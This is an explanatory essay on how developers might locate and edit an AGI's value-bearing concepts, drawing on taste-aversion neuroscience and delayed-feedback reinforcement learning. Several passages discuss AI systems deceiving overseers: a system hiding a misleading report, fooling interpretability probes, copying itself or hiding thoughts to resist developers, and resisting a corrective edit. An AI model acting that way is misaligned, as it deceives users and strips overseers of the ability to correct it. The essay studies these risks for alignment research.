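The search's success depends a good deal on how closely the system's concepts match human ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that they often will, because different learning algorithms tend to find the same "natural abstractions", patterns in the world that don't depend on the particular learner. If human values were such a pattern, a few labelled examples would be enough to identify it.

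Byrnes partly agrees. In a comment on Wentworth's argument for "alignment by default", he notes that people and image-recognition networks both have something like a concept of a tree, while neither has a ready concept of "head or thumb but not any other body part". He compares learning from a few labels to meeting someone who shares no language with you and points at one power outlet, then another. You would assume they meant power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from.

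Byrnes thinks labelled examples probably wouldn't work. He also suggests a method that may not need them, though he thinks it probably wouldn't work either. If the system has learned from human language, people could say "human values" and see which neurons respond.

Part of Byrnes's doubt is about the target. He says he wouldn't recognise what an ideal philosopher would conclude about human values after long reflection, even if he saw ten examples, so it is hardly a natural abstraction. The everyday concept of "human values" is easy to find but incoherent. He expects that an AI that maximised what the phrase means in the average YouTube video would produce plenty of displays of virtue but do little to improve the world. Another participant in the discussion was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other humans, are natural abstractions, but much less confident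 that the values themselves are. With either way of pointing, a better search can't help if the system has no single, sensible concept to find.

### Choosing goals from what a system already knows

Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, argued in 2024 that Byrnes's plan belongs to a wider family of methods, which he calls "goal selection from learned knowledge". In these methods, developers let a system learn by whatever method works best, stop it, and choose its goals from the representations it has formed. Herd contrasts this with the usual approach in reinforcement learning, where developers reward good outcomes and hope that the right goal develops.

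He illustrates the two approaches with the example of teaching an alien what kindness is. A teacher could show the alien many examples of people helping each other, but the alien might conclude that the lesson was about charity, which it looks down on. A teacher who could read the alien's mind could instead wait until it was thinking about kindness and say "that!"

In Herd's version of the plan, the developers tell the system to think about human flourishing and record its internal state. They check as well as they can that the state represents that concept, recreate it, and strengthen the connections from the active neurons to the part of the system that assigns value. This may be a better test than waiting for a character in a video to say the phrase, because the system is supposed to be thinking about the subject itself. But the recorded state will also represent the instruction, the person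 who gave it and the experience of obeying. A deceptive system could think about something else, and Herd concedes that deception could defeat the method if the interpretability tools were poor.

His family of approaches includes two others. In one, developers give a language-model agent its main goal as a written sentence. The other is Wentworth's proposal to find an AI's internal process for searching for plans and redirect it towards a concept the AI has already learned. Byrnes notes that the redirection should also work when programmers build the search process themselves, as they would in a brain-like AGI.

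Herd claims that these methods remove the inner alignment problem, in which a system acquires a goal in training that differs from the one its developers rewarded. The developers choose the goal directly, so the system has no reward to misinterpret. He agrees that they could still choose the wrong representation and that the right one could generalise badly. If they picked "a person saying the words", the system would pursue something nobody wanted, as it might after bad reward training. A commenter also questioned the contrast with reinforcement learning, arguing that reward may itself work by selecting among concepts a system already has. The labelled-video scheme seems to support the commenter, since its assessor is meant to attach to an existing concept of flourishing.

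In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes discusses a proposal by Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, to build an AGI that seeks to empower humanity, which means leaving people with as many options as possible. Cannell hopes to do this mainly with a method modelled on human social instincts, but he suggests using interpretability as well. An agent that lives among other agents has to learn what they want in order to predict them, so researchers would find the circuits that model other agents' values, extract them, and use them in the next agent as proxies for the concept it should come to care about.

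A pattern that represents what other people want is a promising thing to look for, because the agent needs it for prediction and will probably have learned it well. The researchers could also take their time, since the agent would no longer be running. The transplant looks harder, because the extracted circuit gets its inputs from the first agent's world-model, and the next agent will learn its own, in which the same neurons represent other things. Unless the researchers also copied much of the first world-model, they would have to match the two, which is another identification problem.

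Byrnes calls the extraction a perfectly good idea. He says it might not work, whereas Cannell says it might, and he would like a positive reason to expect success. Byrnes responds similarly to Cannell's suggestion that people could listen to an AGI's internal monologue. He says his own monologue is full of made-up terms that mean something only to him, and that he uses the same words for very different thoughts.

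### Before and after the edit

The developers would have to make the edit during training, after the system has learned a concept of flourishing but before it might be able to copy itself elsewhere, hide its thoughts or otherwise undermine the developers. Byrnes hopes the system will gain the needed understanding well before it has the ability and the wish to resist, so that they have time to act. Keeping the system isolated might help, and so might a first stage of training in which it only observes and predicts.

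Setting every other valence to zero could also lead the system to neglect recharging its battery, because doing so would have no appeal. An all-knowing system would avoid this because it would always think "I will recharge my battery and so increase human flourishing", and the second half of that thought has a high valence. A real system can't work out the whole chain of consequences every time. Byrnes thinks brains solve this by giving some valence to whatever has repeatedly led to something valuable, so that a person comes to like keeping a to-do list. He suggests letting the system's old valences fade gradually while it learns new ones for useful steps in the same way.

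But the system would then value the steps as well as the goal, and nothing in its code would distinguish them. It might reflect on its life and decide that the steps were what mattered. Byrnes hopes it would choose flourishing, because a step gets less valence than the thing it leads to, but he admits he doesn't know.

An edit to the wrong concept could be hard to undo. Byrnes argues that a moon-lover would reject a paper substitute, but a commenter who disputed this pointed out that the argument also works in reverse. Someone who already takes the paper circle for the moon will judge any correction by how well it serves the paper circle. Protecting a distant rock is also harder than protecting a piece of paper, so that person would expect the correction to leave them worse off. If the developers had given a high valence to the spoken phrase, the system would have a similar reason to resist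 a second edit.

### Four objections to relying on interpretability

When Byrnes revised his introductory series in 2026, he added a warning to people who expect interpretability to make brain-like AGI safe. He supports the research and would use it as one part of a plan, but he gives four reasons not to depend on it. He thinks these reasons apply whether or not a brain-like system is easier to read than a language model.

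**Some of the world-model may resist understanding.** Byrnes's example is a charismatic salesperson, who relies on thousands of learned habits that are hard to put into words. An optimist can answer that the edit requires only one concept, which people already have a name for. Wentworth also expects that people will be able to grasp the concepts an AI forms that they lack, as someone raised in a desert can learn what snow is. These are good answers for the concept being edited, but they are less reassuring about manipulation, because a system with a salesperson's habits could mislead a user without activating anything that researchers would recognise as deception.

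**There are too many entries.** If one entry takes careful study, people can't study millions. Here too, an optimist can say that the method needs only one, especially if the developers set the rest to zero, and that machines can do much of the reading. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers used smaller AIs to map the combinations of neurons that represent concepts in larger ones. They had some early success, such as finding a combination that represented God in a deliberately simple network of 512 neurons, but the maps have mostly failed to beat simpler methods. That network is also only a distant analogy for the world-model of a brain-like AGI. Setting the other entries to zero removes the need to study them only for a short time, because the system must learn new valences to be useful.

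**The system keeps changing.** A brain-like AGI would go on learning after the edit, so a correct map of its concepts would go out of date. Herd replies that if a concept is a natural abstraction, meaning that it reflects a real pattern in the world, further learning should refine it without changing its meaning much. That is easy to believe of trees but less certain for flourishing. Byrnes says that in his plan the developers would have no control over how the system reinterpreted the concept once the things usually associated with it stopped occurring together. Herd recognises the danger and expects developers to keep the ability to modify their systems. He therefore prefers a more modest goal, "do what I mean, and check with me", which leaves people able to correct a choice that turns out badly.

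**Pauses slow development.** If a company keeps stopping its AGI to examine it, a more careless competitor that lets its system run at full speed may overtake it. Herd thinks that his family of methods would cause little delay. Deep networks learn at a fairly predictable rate, so developers could plan a single stop at a suitable stage, and with a system still below human level they could probably make several attempts in isolation. But if the concept drifts afterwards, the developers have to stop again and repeat the search.

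Continuous monitoring would avoid some of these stops. Byrnes suggested using 30,000 assessors, each for one dictionary word, to report on the system's thoughts while it worked. He thinks they might add only 1 per cent to the computing it needs. But the assessors would have to learn from labels, so researchers would still need to check that the one for "deception" had learned to detect deception itself, rather than the word.

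## Taste aversion: how a brain links illness to an earlier flavour

People must find the right pattern before they can edit a valence by hand. Brains solve a similar problem without outside help when food makes an animal ill. The animal falls ill minutes or hours after eating and then avoids the flavour, which psychologists call conditioned taste aversion. It occurs in humans, rodents and many other animals. One illness can be enough to produce it, even after a delay of several hours, far longer than most synaptic traces last.

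### Which cue gets the blame

Until the 1960s, most theories of learning held that an animal would link two events only if they occurred close together, and usually only after many repetitions. Theorists also tended to assume that an animal could link any cue it noticed to any punishment. *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) showed that the second assumption was wrong.

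Experimenters gave rats sweetened water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. They then gave some rats an electric shock and made others ill, for example with X-rays. Afterwards they tested how the rats responded to the sweet taste and to the "bright, noisy" water separately.

| Punishment | Sweet water | Bright, noisy water |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | No avoidance | Avoidance |
| Illness | Avoidance | No avoidance |

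The shocked rats learned about the light and noise and ignored the taste, so the sick rats' aversion to the taste can't be explained just by rats noticing taste more than light. The rats could learn from either punishment and about either kind of cue, but they linked illness with taste and shock with light and noise.

Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalls that some reviewers wanted fewer treatments, others wanted more, and one objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets only by size, and illness made them avoid pellets only by taste.

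The delta rule from the example of the labelled videos can't produce this pattern, because it changes the weight of every active feature by the same amount. It needs another factor:

Δwᵢ = αgᵢδxᵢ

Here Δwᵢ is the change in the weight of cue i. As before, α is the learning rate, δ is the error and xᵢ is the cue's activity. The new factor gᵢ is a gate that depends on both the cue and the outcome. When the outcome is illness, gᵢ is close to 1 for tastes and close to 0 for lights and noises, and the reverse is true for shock.

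The gate partly solves structural credit assignment. It doesn't bridge the delay between taste and illness, because xᵢ is close to zero once the taste has gone, so the weight hardly changes however open the gate is. Behaviour alone couldn't show how the brain bridges this delay.

### A new flavour and a familiar one

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how mouse brains link illness to an earlier flavour. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid. The flavour was new to some mice, while others had drunk it on each of the four previous days. Thirty minutes after the drink, the researchers injected each mouse with either lithium chloride, which causes a temporary stomach illness, or harmless saline. This made four groups of eight mice.

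Two days later, the mice could choose between Kool-Aid and water. Those that had fallen ill after tasting Kool-Aid for the first time avoided it that day and in tests on the next two. Those that already knew the flavour still preferred it to water, although they had received the same injection after the same drink. So there is a second gate, among tastes, which lets the brain link illness to new flavours but hardly at all to familiar ones.

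To find where the brain distinguished the two cases, the researchers stained brains for FOS, a protein that marks recently active neurons. They did this after the drink, during the illness and after a later taste of the same flavour. A network in the amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats, was more active at all three stages in the mice for which the flavour had been new. The difference was especially clear in the central amygdala.

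A familiar flavour activated other regions, especially the lateral septum. When the researchers artificially activated the lateral septum while mice drank something new, the later illness produced less activity in the central amygdala and the mice didn't learn the aversion properly. This suggests that the brain's response to familiar flavours can weaken the link between a flavour and later illness, even when the flavour is new.

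### Turning the illness signal on and off

CGRP neurons, named after a peptide they produce, carry the illness signal from the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem to the amygdala. In Byrnes's terms, this signal comes from the steering part of the brain.

Zimmerman and colleagues made these neurons sensitive to light. They could then use light to turn the signal on without making the mouse ill, or to block it during a real illness. In other mice, they destroyed the neurons.

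| What the researchers did | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Stimulated CGRP neurons 30 minutes after a new flavour | Mice learned to avoid the flavour |
| Stimulated them 30 minutes after a familiar flavour | No aversion |
| Stimulated only their fibres in the central amygdala after a new flavour | Mice learned to avoid the flavour |
| Silenced those fibres during illness from lithium | Weaker aversion |
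| Destroyed CGRP neurons before training with lithium | Weaker aversion |

Silencing the fibres didn't abolish the aversion, probably because CGRP neurons also send the signal to other regions. But stimulation could produce an aversion without any illness, though not to a familiar flavour. The second gate must therefore depend on the flavour's effect on the brain by the time the signal arrives.

### The flavour becomes active again

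The neurons that responded to the flavour might have stayed active for the whole 30 minutes until the illness signal arrived. They might instead have fallen silent until the signal reactivated them. Or the illness might have activated different neurons, which became part of the flavour's representation only later.

To decide between these possibilities, Zimmerman and colleagues recorded 1,104 neurons in the central amygdalas of eight mice. The mice drank a new flavour from one port and water from another. They then moved to a different chamber, so that the place where they drank couldn't remind them of the flavour.

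The new flavour activated 34 per cent of the neurons, compared with 11 per cent for water. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavour activated 17 per cent. Almost all the neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, which is evidence that they don't stay active continuously. Half an hour later, the researchers stimulated the CGRP neurons in three-second bursts. With each burst, the neurons that preferred the new flavour became strongly active again, while those that preferred water or had no preference responded much less.

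The researchers also trained a detector to distinguish the flavour, water and neither, using the activity recorded while the mice were drinking. It made 4 errors in 720 tests. When they applied it to the activity during stimulation, it repeatedly detected the flavour, though the mice had nothing to drink, and rarely detected water. Illness from lithium had the same effect in four other mice. In four mice without CGRP neurons, lithium did not reactivate the flavour's neurons more than other neurons.

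The next day, the researchers gave the stimulated mice the flavour again and recorded the same neurons. The flavour neurons that had responded most to CGRP stimulation now responded more strongly to the flavour, while the other flavour neurons changed little. Among neurons that had not preferred the flavour at first, a stronger response to stimulation didn't predict a stronger response to the flavour later. This is evidence against the idea that illness recruits new neurons into the flavour's representation.

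When mice drank a new flavour on several days without falling ill, their neural representation of the flavour weakened and came to resemble that of water. Learning therefore changes the representation even without feedback, and late feedback may have less of the original pattern to act on.

These experiments are good evidence that reactivation happens, but weaker evidence that it causes the learning. Destroying the CGRP neurons removes both the illness signal and the reactivation, so the loss of either could explain why learning fails. A more direct test would silence only the flavour's neurons during the illness and leave the illness signal intact. The delay between flavour and illness was also only 30 minutes, and the same process may not explain aversions that form with delays of several hours.

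### A trace as well as a reactivation

CGRP neurons probably connect to much of the central amygdala, so something must make the flavour's neurons respond more than their neighbours. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that a new flavour leaves its neurons easier to excite. They found that a new flavour increased the activity of an enzyme, protein kinase A (PKA), in the central amygdala, while a familiar flavour had little effect. PKA activates another protein, CREB, which can make a neuron more excitable. The increase lasted only tens of seconds, but they presume its later effects last much longer.

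On this account, the change in excitability is an eligibility trace, which the illness signal uses by reactivating the neurons. Carter (2025), a neuroscientist who helped establish the role of CGRP neurons in taste aversion, finds the mechanism compelling but notes that important steps remain untested. Nobody had yet shown that blocking PKA or CREB reduces the reactivation, or that the neurons stay excitable for as long as an animal can still learn the aversion.

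Acetylcholine, a chemical that adjusts how neurons respond to other signals, may provide a longer-lasting trace. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, found that neurons from the parabrachial nucleus release acetylcholine in the central amygdala when a mouse drinks something new and again when the mouse later feels ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine increased the neurons' response to glutamate for long enough to be relevant to this kind of learning. When the researchers reduced the acetylcholine signal in living mice, the mice learned to avoid the flavour less well, and the usual changes in the amygdala did not appear.

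This explanation is the main alternative to reactivation alone, but the two are compatible. CGRP neurons excite the amygdala with glutamate, so neurons that have become more sensitive to glutamate should be easier to reactivate. However, acetylcholine activated central amygdala neurons widely, so it may not explain by itself why the flavour's neurons respond more than others.

*Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the brain has to prepare during the meal for a later illness signal. In the study, 23 per cent of CGRP neurons became active while mice drank a liquid food. Lithium activated a largely separate group, and only 4 per cent responded to both. Silencing CGRP neurons only while the mice drank a new sweet solution prevented the aversion, even though the neurons could still respond to the illness afterwards.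 The mice drank a normal amount on the first day, so the lack of aversion was not due to drinking less of the solution.

This finding makes the stimulation experiments harder to interpret, because the light probably activated both groups of CGRP neurons and may have recreated part of the signal for drinking along with the signal for illness. The recordings with lithium are better evidence, because lithium mostly activates the illness group and still reactivated the neurons that had responded to the flavour.

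Learning from nutrients may need closer timing. *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, a 2025 preprint, describes pilot studies in which mice didn't learn to prefer a flavour when researchers infused nutrients into their stomachs at a time separate from the flavour. The brain may therefore bridge long delays only for illness, or at least not for every consequence of eating.

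People have a more general way to learn from late feedback. Parkinson's disease impairs the striatum's role in learning. *Instrumental learning in social interactions* summarises experiments in which patients with the disease learned poorly from immediate feedback but normally from delayed feedback. In healthy people, delayed feedback produced more activity in the hippocampus, which supports memory for events. In Vahaba's article for Princeton University, the taste-aversion researchers say they hope memory recall will also explain how brains link events separated by a delay in other situations.

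### Why novelty is a good guide to poison

Something an animal ate is a likely cause of a stomach illness, but a food it has often eaten safely is an unlikely one. A simple statistical rule puts the chance that a food is harmful at 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of times the animal has eaten it without harm. The chance is 1/2 for a new food and 1/6 for a food eaten safely four times, as with the mice. If an animal eats both foods and exactly one of them causes an illness, the probability that it was the new food is 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the animal has eaten the familiar food safely fifty times, the probability is 98 per cent.

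There are also few candidates, since an animal may eat only one new thing in a day. And a mistake usually does little harm, because missing one safe drink matters much less than being poisoned. The mice in the experiment wrongly linked their illness to the harmless Kool-Aid, when the injection had caused it. A person who drinks too much tequila with orange juice may likewise go off orange juice.

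Tastes reach the brain through particular nerves and regions, so a fixed connection can direct the illness signal to a place where flavours are represented. Novelty and recent activity then help to pick out the flavour. The innate wiring doesn't have to specify each flavour in advance, so the same mechanism can work for one that evolution didn't anticipate, such as grape Kool-Aid.

### What could play the same role for "dishonest"

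For the 16:00 label to work this way, the gate would have to be open for the idea that the user will believe something false and closed for the other four items in the 10:00 thought. But all five are learned concepts in one world-model. None arrives through its own nerve, so the programmers can't separate them in advance the way anatomy separates tastes from lights.

Relying on novelty would often select the wrong concept. The system may have first seen the failed test that morning but have a long habit of misleading people. In the mice, four harmless drinks of a flavour were enough to stop them from later linking it to illness. By the same rule, a system that had misled people several times without being found out would treat deception as safe, and it would attach the first "dishonest" label to something else.

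A closer counterpart to taste aversion would be a rule that lets the label "dishonest" change the value only of ideas about what other people believe. Programmers might make this possible by giving the system a separate module for modelling other minds. The rule would exclude ideas about the failed test and the wording of the draft. But the idea that the user might discover the omission is also about what the user believes, so the rule couldn't separate lying from getting caught.

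The label would also need a way to reactivate the 10:00 plan. In the mouse, the illness signal directly reactivates neurons that responded to a recent new flavour, because the flavour has probably made them easier to excite. By 16:00, a system that works with people might have had hundreds of ideas about their beliefs, and a signal sent to that whole class of ideas could reactivate many of them. The mouse experiments don't show what would happen in such a case, because the recordings compared a new flavour with plain water. Zimmerman and colleagues leave open how well the illness signal distinguishes one recent flavour from others.

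## Artificial agents that learn from late feedback

A mouse's brain can link illness to a flavour from half an hour earlier partly because its wiring limits which experiences it can link to illness. Researchers who train artificial agents have tried two other ways of linking feedback to the right moment. In one, a person watches the agent and reacts within about a second. In the other, the agent searches its memory for the moment that mattered. These agents are much simpler than a brain-like learner, and most don't plan with a world-model, so they are only an analogy for one.

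### A person at the feedback button

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a method designed for people who can judge how well a task is done but may not know how to program. A person watches an agent on a screen and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent receives no other reward. It learns to predict how much approval each possible action would get, then takes the action with the highest prediction.

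Unlike most reinforcement learners, the agent doesn't add up the approval it expects in the future. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has considered an action's long-term effects before pressing a key. The trainer therefore does most of the temporal credit assignment, and the agent only has to work out which of the last few moments the feedback was for.

In slow tasks, it is easy to match a trainer's key press to the right action. An agent playing the puzzle game Tetris places less than one piece per second, so each press can apply to the latest piece. In Mountain Car, a faster task, a simulated car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer has seen an action and pressed a key, the agent has taken several more.

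TAMER handles this by spreading the credit for each press over recent steps. Let f(x) be the probability density that a person who presses a key is reacting to something from x seconds earlier. A step that began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it gets the credit

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

This is the probability that the person meant that step. The credits for all the steps add up to 1.

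For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone made f uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, which gives it a height of 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second. They cite measurements of human response times in support of the lower limit, but the rest of the distribution was an assumption. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the credits are:

| When the step took place | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | 0 | 0 |
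| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 seconds | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the car was accelerating left during the step that gets 0.25 of the credit and right during the two that get 0.375 each. The press counts as +1, the agent predicted 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. In a simplified version with one weight for each direction, the delta rule raises the weight for accelerating right by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 and the weight for accelerating left by 0.025. If the trainer meant only one of these actions, some of the credit goes to the wrong one, and later presses have to correct it.

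Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game on average by the third game. One agent that learned without a trainer cleared 5 lines at that stage and reached its peak of 50 only after 120 games. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents with human trainers did better over 20 attempts than agents that learned alone, although the difference was smaller and depended on the trainer. People without a computer science background trained the car at least as well as those with one.

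*Deep TAMER* (2017) combined the method with deep neural networks. People took 15 minutes to train agents to play the Atari game Bowling. In one group, the algorithm spread credit evenly over the period from 0.28 to 4 seconds before each response from the trainer. Six of the nine trainers in that group produced an agent that played better than they did.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

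TAMER treats a press as a rating of an action, independent of how well the agent usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by asking people to train a virtual dog online. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. People rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

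The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked through the green squares, some saw a mediocre dog that took a detour, and others saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On average, people rated its first step positively if the detour was an improvement and negatively if it wasn't. The average rating was 9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre one and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

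The researchers' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), interprets feedback as a comparison with the agent's current policy, meaning its usual choice of actions in each situation. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the agent's expected reward if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. V(s) is its expected reward if it also uses the policy to choose the first action. An action's advantage is Q − V. Suppose the worst, middling and best actions have Q values of 1, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 1 and the middling action's advantage is about +4. That advantage falls to about −5 once the agent nearly always takes the best action, because V is then about 10.

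COACH uses the feedback to change the policy directly. It first shifts each press back by a fixed delay to allow for reaction time, which the researchers put at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. An eligibility trace then spreads the feedback over earlier decisions.

They tested the algorithm on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and the delay was six decisions, or 0.198 seconds. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a game controller with three feedback buttons. The +1 and −1 buttons used a trace that keeps 0.95 of its strength per decision, so it halves in about 0.45 seconds. The +4 button used a trace that keeps 0.9999 of its strength per decision, so it takes almost four minutes to halve.

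The trainer could choose a button to set how much of the robot's recent behaviour the feedback covered. In one exercise, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then pressed +4. Because this button used a long trace, the reward covered the whole approach, and the robot later went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes.

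TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. It also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer taught it to stay still near the ball by rewarding it with many rapid presses, and later rewarded it with a single press. Because TAMER predicts the size of the feedback, the smaller reward lowered its estimate for staying still, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour.

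The proof that COACH converges depends on the form of the feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the algorithm could learn poor behaviour under three kinds of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges under all three.

### Live feedback in 2025 and 2026

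Researchers still use this kind of training. TAMER appears in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), a study of how a robot's appearance relates to people's tendency to give it overly positive feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the main theoretical lesson of these methods is that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. It classifies TAMER as a replacement for the task's reward and COACH as guidance that acts on the learning update.

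Newer methods also try to reduce the time a person must spend watching. The GUIDE system learns to predict a trainer's live scores, so training can continue after the trainer leaves. But people's standards change during a session, as the dog experiment would suggest, so a score of 5 may not mean the same thing ten minutes later. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) therefore compares scores only within a short time window and learns which of two pieces of behaviour the person preferred.

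The best-known descendant of this work, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also relies on comparisons. It is now widely used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes TAMER as one of the first similar approaches. In the main early study, from 2017, people compared recordings of an agent playing Atari games. This method needs no model of human reaction times, because people can judge a recording whenever they like. However, each judgement applies to a whole recording, so the learner has to work out which part of it was better.

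### Sending value back to a remembered moment

Some agents can look for the relevant moment themselves. In Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, a team at DeepMind introduced temporal value transport. The method uses the agent's own memory searches to decide where late value should go:

1. At each time step, the agent compresses the current image, its last action and its last reward into a list of numbers. It combines these with its recent internal state and stores the result in memory.
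2. To choose actions and predict reward, the agent compares a search key with all the stored entries. Each entry gets an attention weight, and the closest matches get the most.
3. The agent also computes a "read strength", which determines how sharply the search focuses on the best matches. If this rises above a threshold, the algorithm treats the search as a link between the present and the remembered moments.
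4. The algorithm takes the value the agent now predicts and adds a share of it to the reward at each remembered moment.
5. The agent learns from the changed rewards in the usual way, as if some of the later reward had arrived at the earlier moment.

The fourth step uses the formula

r(t) ← r(t) + αw(t)V(t′+1)

Here t′ is the time of the memory search, t is the remembered moment and w(t) is that moment's attention weight. V(t′+1) is the value the agent predicts one step after the search, when the memory has influenced the prediction. The factor α discounts the transported value and is not a learning rate. With α at 0.9, a predicted value of 10 and an attention weight of 0.3, the remembered moment gets an extra reward of 2.7. The pseudocode in Hung and colleagues' 2018 preprint leaves out very recent moments because ordinary learning can already reach them.

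In the team's main test, an agent first had to find a coloured square in a two-room maze, with no reward for finding it. It then spent 30 seconds in another room collecting apples worth five points each. Finally, it could earn a smaller reward by choosing the matching colour from four squares. An agent that collected apples and ignored the maze would still score well, so it had little incentive to look for the square.

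The agent with value transport learned to search for the square, and it also succeeded with a 60-second delay. An otherwise identical agent without transport wandered the maze at random. It sometimes saw the square by accident, so it chose correctly slightly more often than chance, but only slightly. Two simpler agents also failed to learn the search. Memory alone was therefore not enough, since the agent without transport could store and recall the colour but didn't learn to look for it.

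Another task is closer to the misleading report, because an early action causes a later result. The agent had a chance to pick up a key, then collected apples, and later came to a door that only the key could open. At first, it picked up the key by accident in a few attempts. At the door, it learned to recall whether it had the key, because this helped it predict the reward. This recall then triggered the transport of value back to the moment it had picked up the key.

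The apples impair learning as much as the delay does. When the apples' total value varied little between attempts, a simple agent that didn't discount future rewards could learn to fetch the key. As the variation increased, the agent performed worse because it couldn't separate the effect of the key from chance differences in apple reward. Value transport skips the apple-collecting period, so the apples add much less noise.

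The method also worked when every outcome was bad. In one test, choosing one key led to a penalty of −1, choosing another led to −10, and choosing neither led to −20. This matters because a label such as "dishonest" is a penalty. But transport can do harm when a task has no long delay, because the agent may recall an irrelevant moment by chance and reward it. Transport made the agent slightly worse at one such task. Hung and colleagues also say that the method learns slowly, while people can quickly discover connections across long intervals.

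### Learning which moments predict the result

*RUDDER* (2018) uses a neural network to predict an attempt's total reward from the full sequence of situations and actions. The algorithm then calculates how much each situation and action contributed to the prediction and moves a corresponding share of the reward to that step. In one comparison, as the delay rose from 10 to 50, learning time grew almost sevenfold for a standard method that waits for the final outcome and by about a tenth for RUDDER.

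*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors, one of which shares the total reward equally among all the steps. This requires no recall, but it gives irrelevant steps as much credit as important ones, and the learner needs many attempts to tell them apart.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, train a network to explain each reward using the agent's past situations:

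r(t) ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ)[c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

The state at step t is sₜ, and b(sₜ) is that state's own contribution to the current reward. The function c estimates how much each earlier state contributes, and the gate g, between 0 and 1, determines whether those contributions matter now. After training, the agent gets c(s) as an extra reward as soon as it reaches state s, before the real reward arrives.

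In one test of this method, an agent plays a game where it catches falling balls but learns its score only after the twentieth. With synthetic returns, the agent learned to catch all twenty, and the extra reward rose sharply whenever it caught one. Without synthetic returns, it averaged 13. In the Atari game Skiing, which also delays its reward, the method reached human performance in 1/25 of the steps the previous best agent needed. One limitation is that the method assumes each past state contributes to only one later reward.

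### Remembering is easier than assigning credit

Hung and colleagues' maze suggests that an agent can remember an event without learning what to do about it. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) separated these two abilities more clearly in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*. They compared transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with LSTMs, an older type that carries a running memory from step to step.

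The agents had to walk down a long corridor and turn the correct way at the end. In the memory version, an agent started beside a sign that showed which way to turn. It saw the sign automatically and received an immediate penalty if it didn't keep moving down the corridor, so it only had to remember the direction. In the credit-assignment version, the sign was one step behind the starting point. The agent had to learn to take that step back, even though this helped only at the end of the corridor.

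Transformers solved the memory version with corridors of up to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the credit-assignment version, both failed at 250 steps. Transformers did better than LSTMs at about 100 steps, and a second layer helped at such medium distances, but four layers did no better than two. A similar test with a key and a door had much the same result.

The results show that a memory reaching back to 10:00 would not by itself make a system learn from what happened then. They don't show that large models, or transformers with a method for redistributing reward, would fail. The networks were very small by current standards, and the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning, deliberately leaving out methods that use transformers to redistribute reward.

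### The label at 16:00

If a person pressed a TAMER button at 16:00, TAMER would assign all the credit to whatever the system had been doing less than a second earlier. COACH's slowest trace would do little better, since after six hours it would retain about 4 × 10⁻²⁹ of its strength. Knox and Stone recognised this limit and left tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results for future work, and the misleading report has both.

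The person could instead play back a recording of the morning and press the button at the right time. TAMER would then find the moment to within a fraction of a second. But the recording may show only the finished report going out at 10:05, because the system formed the plan five minutes earlier without doing anything visible. Even if the person knew when the plan was formed, a system with ten thoughts a second would have about four thoughts in TAMER's 0.4-second window, each made up of several concepts.

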